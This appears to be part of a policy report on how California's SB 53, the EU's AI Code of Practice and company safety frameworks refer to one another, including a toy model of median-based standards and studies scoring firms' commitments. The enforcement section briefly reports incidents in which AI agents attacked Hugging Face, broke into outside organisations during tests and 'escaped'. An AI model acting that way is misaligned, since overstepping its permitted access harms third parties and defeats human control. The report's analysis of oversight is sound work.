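The Code's glossary defines best practice as whatever is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks "at any given point in time". The definition depends only on what the regulated companies accept. If they all filtered their models' answers about pathogens in the same mediocre way and considered this the best available method, it would be best practice under the Code, whether or not it would stop a determined attacker.

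State of the art is more demanding. The glossary defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Universities, government institutes and independent testers all contribute to that forefront, so the companies cannot hold it back by agreeing among themselves. But the companies hold most of the relevant technology, and the definition still takes their accepted practice as its starting point. State of the art also describes a position relative to the rest of the field, not a level of protection. If nobody yet knows how to control a certain risk, the best available method may still be inadequate.

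Both definitions also act as dynamic references, because the Code's requirements can rise, or in principle fall, as practice in the field changes, even if its wording stays the same.

The task determines which of the two standards applies. Signatories must adopt a state-of-the-art framework and keep it up to date, and they must use at least state-of-the-art methods for model evaluation, risk modelling and risk estimation. Safeguards must be "appropriate", a requirement that, under the glossary, a company can meet through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. According to one of the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art.

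"Appropriate" is partly independent of accepted practice, because it also means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. An accepted practice that plainly did not work would not be appropriate. The Code also requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against attempts to get around them. How robust they must be depends on how much risk may remain, which the Code lets the provider decide.

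### The provider sets the acceptable risk

Under Commitment 4 of the Code, each signatory specifies its own criteria for deciding whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. It may develop, release or use the model only if it determines that the risks meet those criteria. The Code sets no limit on the probability of a catastrophe or the number of expected deaths.

It does constrain how the company reaches its decision. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must also explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate what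 the model can do.

The made-up Californian developer from the previous section, which left its mitigations to a committee's judgement, would find this much harder to satisfy than SB 53. As a signatory, it would need measurable tiers with a stated safeguard for each, and it would normally have to bring in independent evaluators. Before release, it would have to send the AI Office a report justifying in detail why the model's risks were acceptable and stating the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office would also receive the unredacted framework, whereas SB 53 lets a developer redact the copy it publishes.

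The Code also requires the company to assess its own framework at least once a year while it has a model on the market. The company must assess both whether it followed the framework and whether the framework is adequate for the risks. SB 53 hardly addresses adequacy, although under the Code, too, the company is the first to judge it.

If the developer then decided that its weak content filter was acceptable, the Commission could reject that decision, since Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risk and does not make the provider's opinion final. But the Commission would have to explain what mitigation would have been adequate, and neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical threshold. It would probably compare the filter with other companies' safeguards and with published research.

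CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has described the safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice". That is accurate for the process of assessing risk but less so for the amount of risk that may remain, because two signatories could carefully follow the same process and accept very different levels of risk.

### Relief for models like earlier ones

The Code requires less of a company whose new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. A company can skip independent external evaluation of the new model for the risk in question, and need not give outside evaluators access to it after release. If the new model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk, the company also need not update its report every six months.

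To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different risk scenario, must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must have no known features that would materially increase the risk. This is sensible, because a slightly smaller version of a well-tested model probably needs little further testing. The strength of the comparison as evidence depends on the reference model.

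A model can serve as the reference if it has gone through the Code's full assessment, its own provider found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office received the report, which the Office does not have to approve. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve, even if nobody assessed it by the Code's methods. In both cases, the company needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The reference is usually one of the company's own models, but it could be another company's if enough information is available, including the model's parameters.

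A separate exemption depends more directly on what other developers do. The Code's security commitment, which is meant to prevent theft or unauthorised release of a model, does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is freely available. But one developer, possibly outside Europe, can then end this commitment for many others by releasing a strong open model. The Act's duty to provide adequate cybersecurity would still apply.

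Some of the Code's content comes from sources other than AI companies and the chairs' own judgement. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, notes that the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. These rules cover how a company organises its risk management, not how safe its models must be.

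| Provision | Who wrote the rule | What supplies its content |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk | The EU legislature, in Article 55 | The Act, as the AI Office and the courts interpret it |
| "Best practice" | The Code's chairs | What other providers accept |
| "State of the art", including the duty to adopt a state-of-the-art framework | The legislature used the phrase for model evaluation; the chairs defined and extended it | Leading research, governance and technology, beyond what providers accept |
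| Risk acceptance criteria | The chairs | The provider's own decision, which the AI Office can challenge |
| Relief for "similarly safe" models | The chairs | An earlier model, usually one whose risks its provider accepted |
| Exemption from the security commitment | The chairs | The capabilities of models that other developers release openly |
| Responsibility for risk within the company | The chairs | Practice in other safety-critical industries |

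### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code.

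So far the Commission has mainly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers can be fined, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself.

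OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent incidents are the first serious test of these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic later disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 6 November the Office sent them more specific questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

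Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. The Code requires a signatory to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. California's emergency office, by contrast, decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report.

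The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine against either company.

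The first question in any case would be whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers both companies' tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents may also amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The wording of Article 55 gives this argument some support, because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development.

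The Code is clearer. Its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Commission enforces the Act, not the Code. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission could not fine either company merely for breaking that promise.

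## When do laws and company frameworks end up relying on each other?

California and the EU both base part of their rules for advanced AI on what developers already do. Developers then write frameworks to comply with those rules and cite them as sources. Such cross-references are common in regulated fields. Building codes, for example, draw on engineering practice, and engineers design to the code.

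A problem arises when the law judges whether safety measures are adequate by what companies do, while companies judge it by what the law requires. A working label for this is circular deference, although it is not a settled legal term. Someone who looks in either the law or the companies' documents for how safe a model must be finds a reference to the other. An independent standard would break the circle because its content does not depend on what the regulated companies choose to do or write.

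### OpenAI's legal framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to OpenAI (2026), its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to severe risks, and the new one applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. The new document is OpenAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it must have as a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI designed it to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of these and other laws.

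In the introduction to its framework, OpenAI says its approach was informed by ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST risk management framework, "frontier safety laws in relevant jurisdictions", METR's 2023 proposal for responsible scaling policies, and industry best practices. SB 53, one of those laws, requires OpenAI to describe in the same framework how it incorporates standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The legislature had already named company frameworks as an industry best practice. So the law refers to industry practice, which consists partly of frameworks like OpenAI's, and OpenAI's framework refers to the law.

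The framework's rules for its own revision work the same way. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months. Its legal department considers factors including changes in law or regulatory guidance, incidents elsewhere in the industry, and "new industry best practices and standards", and determines which updates will keep the framework "state-of-the-art and adequate for its purpose". If several other developers adopted a new test for biological risk, OpenAI's lawyers might add it to the framework, and SB 53 would then require OpenAI to run it, without any action by the legislature. OpenAI might also remove a test from the framework if the other developers dropped it.

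However, much of the framework's content comes from outside OpenAI. Its definition of systemic risk uses the figures for deaths and damage from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, though only as an example of severe harm, and it omits the serious injuries that the act also counts. Its four risk categories are those of the EU's Code, but the capability tiers within them are largely OpenAI's own. For instance, the second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the "High" threshold of the Preparedness Framework.

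### Anthropic, Google and others

Anthropic had separated its legal and voluntary documents earlier, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Its announcement said that much of the framework evolved from practices Anthropic had followed for years, and that other laboratories had adopted similar ones. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic believes "best practices should be", even where that differs from the law.

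According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic also says that its policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop frameworks, and that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then codified the idea. The dates fit this account, although METR and the Seoul summit also contributed. If it is broadly right, Anthropic's policy became industry practice and then law, and Anthropic wrote a second document to comply. SB 53 requires that document to describe how it incorporates best practices, which the original policy had helped to define.

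Anthropic argued that the law, by making existing practices compulsory, prevents companies from quietly abandoning them when models become more capable or competition intensifies. This is an improvement over a voluntary promise, though it does more to ensure that companies have a framework than to ensure any particular level of safety.

By contrast, Google appears not to have written a separate compliance framework, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI. The review tentatively approves of this but criticises the Frontier Safety Framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

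A footnote in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the documents that informed it, including guidance from the UK government, work by METR, technical reports from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. It also cites Anthropic's announcement of its SB 53 framework, so one developer's account of how it complies with the law has become a source for another developer's safety framework.

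Google also uses other companies' conduct to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. It recommends a security level for models that reach each of its critical capability thresholds, but it may accept a lower level, for example if that level matches "the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities". When Google considers releasing a model that could help an attacker, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. If so, the release probably adds little risk.

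This reasoning about added risk is sound if the other model will remain available whatever Google does, as with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. It is weaker if both companies can still change their safeguards. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models with weak protections. Each can correctly argue that withdrawing its own model would achieve little while the other's remained available, so neither strengthens its protections, and an attacker can use either model. This kind of circular reasoning can arise without any law. Google acknowledges the collective problem, writing that its measures would effectively reduce risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

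The capability thresholds themselves are more stable. Google measures how much a model adds to a threat against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's biological and chemical tier uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Neither baseline changes when a competitor releases a stronger model or one with weaker safeguards.

Elon Musk's company xAI shows how quickly wording can spread. In a December 2025 version of its framework, xAI (2025) stated simply that the document "complies with" SB 53. For the next version, xAI (2026) took its four main risks from the EU's Code. Two consecutive sentences in that version, on how xAI decides whether to accept a risk, are identical to sentences OpenAI published a month earlier, including the phrase "the sufficiency of implemented safeguards proportionate to the level of risk". xAI may have copied them, or both companies may have used a common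 source. In the second sentence, each company promises to review its risk tiers for every category. OpenAI sets out tiers for three of its four categories, but xAI's discussion of individual risks includes only benchmarks and safeguards, with no tiers.

### Who cites whom

The list below shows the main references among these documents. A dagger (†) marks a source that AI developers do not control, or content from such a source.

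- SB 53 refers to national standards†, international standards† and industry-consensus best practices. The legislature supplied the definition of catastrophic risk†.
- The EU's Code refers to best practice and to the state of the art, which includes outside research†. Its chairs supplied the four main risks† and the duty to set measurable tiers†.
- OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to SB 53†, the Code†, ISO/IEC 42001†, the NIST framework†, METR's proposal† and industry best practices.
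- Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework responds to SB 53† and builds on Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy.
- Google's Frontier Safety Framework refers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, Anthropic's SB 53 announcement, the Frontier Model Forum, UK government guidance†, METR† and security levels from the research organisation RAND†.
- xAI's framework refers to the Code†, the NIST framework†, ISO/IEC 42001† and, in its 2025 version, SB 53†.
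- Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* refers to regulatory requirements† and industry best practices. Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', and may reconsider its safeguards as "industry practices evolve".
- METR's template for a safety framework refers to the Code†, SB 53† and METR's own survey of company policies.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any developer may copy, with a colour key showing which passages derive from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. A developer that adopted it would be using text that partly summarises what other developers already do. METR warns that it does not believe the template is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Some of the text is still quite specific. For example, a model enters a higher tier for cyberattacks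 when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outsider could test a model against that threshold without asking the developer what it meant.

Company frameworks draw on many outside sources, but some are more useful than others. Most of these sources define harms, prescribe procedures or cover information security, a field that had established standards long before the current AI models. OpenAI aligns its security programme with ISO 27001 and undergoes outside audits. xAI bases its security standards on a NIST publication. Google adopts the goals of RAND's security levels but not the concrete measures that RAND lists under them. None of these sources specifies how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

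### Cross-references that add content and those that do not

One can check whether a cross-reference does harm by tracing a term in a framework from document to document until reaching something definite.

The term "catastrophic risk" is a harmless case of a law and a company framework relying on each other. OpenAI's framework refers to SB 53, whose definition of the term includes numbers that OpenAI cannot change. SB 53 in turn refers to the thresholds that a developer uses, and OpenAI's framework describes several. The two documents cite each other, but the legislature decided which harms count, and the company worked out which capabilities might lead to them.

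OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". It gives no figure for either, and neither do the texts it refers to. SB 53, the Code, the NIST framework and METR's 2023 proposal all leave the level to the developer, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets none. Industry best practice offers little help, because Google and xAI also promise to keep risks "acceptable" by their own assessment.

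The search therefore ends with OpenAI's own judgement. This is delegation but not yet circular deference, since OpenAI does not claim that complying with the law makes a model safe enough. It calls the legal requirements a baseline and says its internal practices sometimes go beyond them. The deference would become circular if a regulator or court judged whether OpenAI's level was acceptable by looking at other developers, and they had all settled on whatever the law seemed to require. The Code's definition of best practice makes this possible, and malpractice law has had a similar feedback problem.

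The citations can mislead readers even if they don't form a full circle. Someone who sees two laws, an international standard and a federal framework behind a company's promise may assume that at least one of them sets a required level of safety.

Descriptions of industry practice can also turn into rules by accident. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset that pairs rules with real cases, uses SB 53's finding about existing industry practice as a "source rule". It labels the thin documentation for Mixtral, a model Mistral released in late 2023, as a violation of that rule. But the finding imposes no duty, and SB 53 took effect two years after the model's release.

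### Three tests of independence

One test is whether a company can follow its framework and still break the law. If it cannot, the law enforces the company's promises but adds no requirements of its own. Under SB 53 it can, but only by breaching duties that have little to do with how safe its models are. A developer that kept every promise in its framework could still violate the act by breaking its ban on false statements, or by failing to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, which are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act passes the test more fully, because the Commission can find a provider's mitigation inadequate even if the provider followed its framework exactly.

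It also matters whether all companies can fail a standard at once. Every driver can exceed a speed limit, because the limit does not depend on how fast people drive, but drivers could not all break a rule to keep up with traffic. The Code's definition of best practice is like the traffic rule, because it depends on what providers accept, so the practices they accept as best will always meet it.

AI companies' safety frameworks can all fail when judged by an outside standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The best score was 34 per cent (Anthropic), the worst was 8 per cent (Cohere), and the median was 18 per cent. Half of the companies were above or close to the group's average, but all of them did badly by the standards of older industries.

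The scores measure what companies commit to on paper, not how dangerous their models are, so a careful company with a vague framework would score poorly. The researchers suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Someone could also dispute whether rules for reactors suit software, but that is a question about the right standard, which no one could raise just by comparing the 12 companies with one another. SB 53 comes close to distinguishing existing industry practice from the right standard. According to the text at Public.Law, the act encourages developers to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices" when they release a model. It does not require them to, nor does it explain what would count as superior.

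The last test is whether anyone can change the content in the ordinary course of administration without the companies' consent. Amendment by the legislature does not count, because it is always possible. No California agency can raise the level of protection in a developer's framework. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that regulators should be able to update rules as needed to keep up with the technology. In Europe, the AI Office can partly do this through its guidance on the Code. A standard can pass this test even if companies help write it, provided that they cannot block a change.

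| Rule | Can a company follow its framework and still fail? | Can all companies fail at once? | Who can change the content without their consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, on the level of safety | Hardly | Only by breaking their own promises | The legislature |
| SB 53, on false statements | Yes | Yes | The legislature; courts decide what is reasonable |
| The Code's "best practice" | Yes, if its framework lags behind other providers' | No | The AI Office, in part, through guidance |
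| Article 55 of the AI Act | Yes | Yes, in principle | The EU legislature; the AI Office and courts interpret it |
| New York's RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Yes | Yes | The legislature; courts would have decided what risk was unreasonable |

These tests measure a law's independence, not its quality. A law that only regulated the format of developers' safety reports would pass all three without protecting anyone.

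### An illustration with five firms

A small made-up model shows how a circular standard behaves over time. Suppose safety can be measured on a single scale, where higher numbers mean more protection. Left to themselves, five firms would choose levels 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The legal minimum is the median of current practice, the middle value when the firms are ranked. Each firm adopts its own choice or the legal minimum, whichever is higher, and the median is then recalculated.

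| Current demand | What the five firms do | Next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4, 6, 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7 |

If *D* is the current demand, the next one is the larger of 4 and *D*. A demand below 4 rises to 4, because the middle firm would choose 4 anyway. Any demand of 4 or more sustains itself. The demand would stay at 7 if the legislature first measured practice after a frightening accident, when the firms had temporarily raised their protection to 7, but at 4 if it first measured in a quiet year.

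The law does some good even at 4, since it forces the two least careful firms to improve. But the circle preserves a level whether or not it is the right one. If preventing a disaster takes a level of 5, a demand of 4 is too weak and a demand of 7 is stricter than necessary. If it takes 9, all five firms are unsafe. The formula gives the same answer in each case because it has no term for harm. Because the new demand is always the median, at least three of the five firms already meet it when the law sets it, so all five can never fail the new demand at once.

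Small habits can change the demand. Suppose that firms fear penalties and aim one point above the demand, unless they would already choose a higher level. The next demand is max(4, *D* + 1). If the demand starts at 4, practice becomes 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8, so the demand rises to 5, then to 6, 7 and beyond. Nothing in the model stops this rise, although in reality the cost eventually would.

If firms expect weak enforcement and aim one point below the current demand, *D*, the next demand is max(4, *D* − 1). A demand of 7 falls to 6, then 5, then 4, where it stops because the middle firm would choose 4 without any law.

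That floor therefore depends on the firms' own preferences, which competition may change. Suppose a race for customers lowers every firm's own choice by two points, to 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6. If the demand is already 4 and everyone obeys, practice becomes 4, 4, 4, 4 and 6, and the demand stays at 4. The law has preserved the middle of the industry, much as Anthropic hoped SB 53 would. The average still falls from 5.2 to 4.4, because the law doesn't require the two most careful firms to stay above the minimum. If the firms also aim one point low, the demand falls to 3 and then to 2. If the race comes before the law first measures practice, the demand starts at 2 or soon settles there.

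Real firms may also adjust their choices in response to their competitors. In a second post about Anthropic's revised policy, Mowshowitz interprets it as saying that Anthropic plans at least to match strong safeguards at other companies, but no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if others have gone ahead. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. If the middle firm in the model set its level this way, neither its 4 nor the demand would be fixed.

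The model simplifies a great deal. SB 53 does not require firms to match a median, and protection against pathogens and protection against theft do not lie on one scale. The model fits better where a regulator or court treats common practice as sufficient. "Best practice" might also mean the practice of the most careful firm instead of the median. The next demand would be max(8, *D*), which is much stricter but would still depend on one firm's preference.

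A minimum set independently of the firms changes the result. Suppose a regulator studies accidents and tests, concludes that 5 is the lowest acceptable score, and requires it. If the original five firms aim one point low, they end up at 4, 4, 4, 6 and 8. Three are then in breach, and their shared shortfall does not lower the requirement. The regulator might be wrong about 5, but if new evidence supported 6, it could raise the requirement before any firm had changed its own score.

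## What holds a company to a framework it can rewrite?

SB 53 lets a developer change its safety framework at any time, provided that it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days. The act therefore penalizes a company for breaking a commitment in its framework, but not if the company removes the commitment first.

OpenAI can revise its framework without the agreement of anyone outside the OpenAI group. According to the framework it wrote for SB 53 and the EU's Code, senior executives or the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may propose a change, and the legal department oversees it. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them in a changelog. Employees, customers and the press may still object if OpenAI weakens the framework, but pressure from competitors mostly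 favors weakening it.

### Revisions at four companies

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, relays two explanations from inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under it. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

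Karnofsky's reason deserves some weight, because a strict rule does little good if it distorts the test that triggers it. But the distortion arises because Anthropic both runs the test and bears the consequences of failing it, so Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by having an outsider run the test. Kaplan's reason would apply even if the tests were perfect, and two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted it in July 2024. They argued that investors would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns, and that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

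OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" them. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described this as the company no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it dropped the category because the framework covers only "severe" harms, and persuasion did not meet its definition. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society must be part of the answer to persuasive AI, but pointed out that the old framework's highest threshold described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

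AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the revised framework "clearly better but underspecified". It praised the attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, but complained that the framework did not specify how confident the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

OpenAI had removed manipulation from its published commitments. It restored it in May 2026, in the framework it wrote for legal compliance, because signatories of the EU's Code must consider that risk. In that framework, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory," prefers monitoring after release to testing before it, and sets no definite threshold.

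OpenAI is revising the Preparedness Framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan in August. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A law that froze frameworks would prevent changes that strengthen them as well as changes that weaken them.

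Two other companies changed their frameworks with less explanation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In February 2025 xAI promised to let outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately of certain dangers. By August it had dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind's second version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous speed-up in AI research. The third version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also replaces three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". The researchers caution that a company may weaken its public text without weakening its practice, or may have learned that an earlier promise was badly designed. Without a change log, outsiders cannot tell which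 happened. The researchers contrast both cases with Anthropic, which published a long explanation for dropping the pause.

### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks let the company do less if a competitor does less, so it does not need to revise anything.

- Anthropic's version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act.
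- OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder.
- Google DeepMind's allowance for weighing a release against competitors' models first appeared in the third version of its framework.
- Meta's threshold, in the version that SaferAI assessed, applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat.

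The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended this approach, arguing that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful developer whose rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Critics reply that one company's lower standards then become the baseline for the rest.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditions address part of this objection. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge the risk would have made the change public, and OpenAI's condition would rule out a relaxation that makes the world more dangerous. But each company decides for itself whether its condition is met, and "overall risk" is hard for outsiders to measure.

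These clauses could also limit what a state can enforce. If a developer's framework under SB 53 included one, a developer that relied on it would still be following its framework, so the state could not treat the weaker safeguards as a breach. The developer would probably not have to publish a justification either, because the framework's text would not have changed. Its next report on a new model would still have to describe the risks truthfully.

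### One document for the law, another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary safety policy in addition to the framework they wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic wants to be free to differ from the law about best practice. OpenAI similarly says its Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, so it may define catastrophic risk differently from SB 53 and does not depend on the statutes' computing thresholds.

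These are reasonable grounds for having two documents, but they don't explain why the legal one should be less specific. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance framework as "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy, because the framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for a group that campaigns against such practices, but SaferAI's researchers had also found the voluntary policy "more comprehensive", and so scored it instead of the compliance framework.

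OpenAI's legal framework has a similar gap. It describes some risk tiers in useful detail, but commits OpenAI to "appropriate" mitigations without assigning particular safeguards to particular tiers. The framework has no competitor clause, but OpenAI could still respond to a rival's weaker safeguards by changing its view of what is appropriate.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer tells the public about managing catastrophic risk, including in its voluntary documents. The state could sue Anthropic if its voluntary policy described a safeguard that Anthropic knew it did not have, but the ban would not apply if Anthropic openly withdrew the safeguard.

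### Does liability make promises weaker?

A company that can be fined for breaking a specific promise has a reason to make vaguer promises. The two compliance frameworks are the best evidence that companies respond this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but treats that exposure as part of the purpose of publishing a framework.

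Liability does not seem to be the main cause of the revisions. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks in August and September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, though they may have anticipated it. Anthropic dropped the pause provision from its voluntary policy, which SB 53 does not require it to follow. Competition was enough to produce these changes without any threat of a fine.

Anthropic argues that the law prevents quiet retreats, which is plausible for edits like those at xAI and Google DeepMind. If either company made a similar material change to its SB 53 framework today, it would have to publish its reasons, and journalists and rival companies could quote them. But the largest retreat so far, Anthropic's decision to drop its pause, was public. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, accepted the criticism, and went ahead.

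Both arguments rest on a few cases, and nobody knows what these companies would have written if SB 53 had not passed. Still, the evidence suggests that a duty to explain makes unexplained edits harder but has much less effect on a company willing to defend its decision in public.

### How companies score

Two studies have measured the companies' promises more systematically. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 companies on four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. The median score was 18 per cent.

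Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could check. Nine scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, although an earlier OpenAI framework had set up a dedicated workstream for this. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 per cent.

The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 companies had adopted on each criterion. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by imitating one another. But a law that required today's best practice on every criterion would still fall well short of the researchers' benchmark, the standards of older industries, which they call aspirational.

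*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed the conduct of 16 companies against eight commitments they signed between July 2023 and July 2024, on matters such as adversarial testing, security, watermarking and public reporting. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two of them scored each item independently and agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores before the whole group discussed the rest.

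The average company scored 53 per cent. Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Safety framework, SaferAI | White House commitments, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google (SaferAI scored Google DeepMind) | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

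The other frameworks in SaferAI's assessment scored 24 per cent (G42), 16 per cent (xAI), 11 per cent (Magic) and 10 per cent (Naver). In the White House study, IBM scored 53 per cent and Salesforce 50 per cent. Adobe, Palantir, Inflection, Stability AI and Scale AI each scored 37 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13 per cent.

The two studies rank the companies in a broadly similar order, but OpenAI's score in one is two and a half times its score in the other. Most of that gap probably comes from their different scoring criteria. Wang and colleagues gave a point if a company had published evidence of a constructive step, whereas SaferAI scored each text against its much stricter benchmark.

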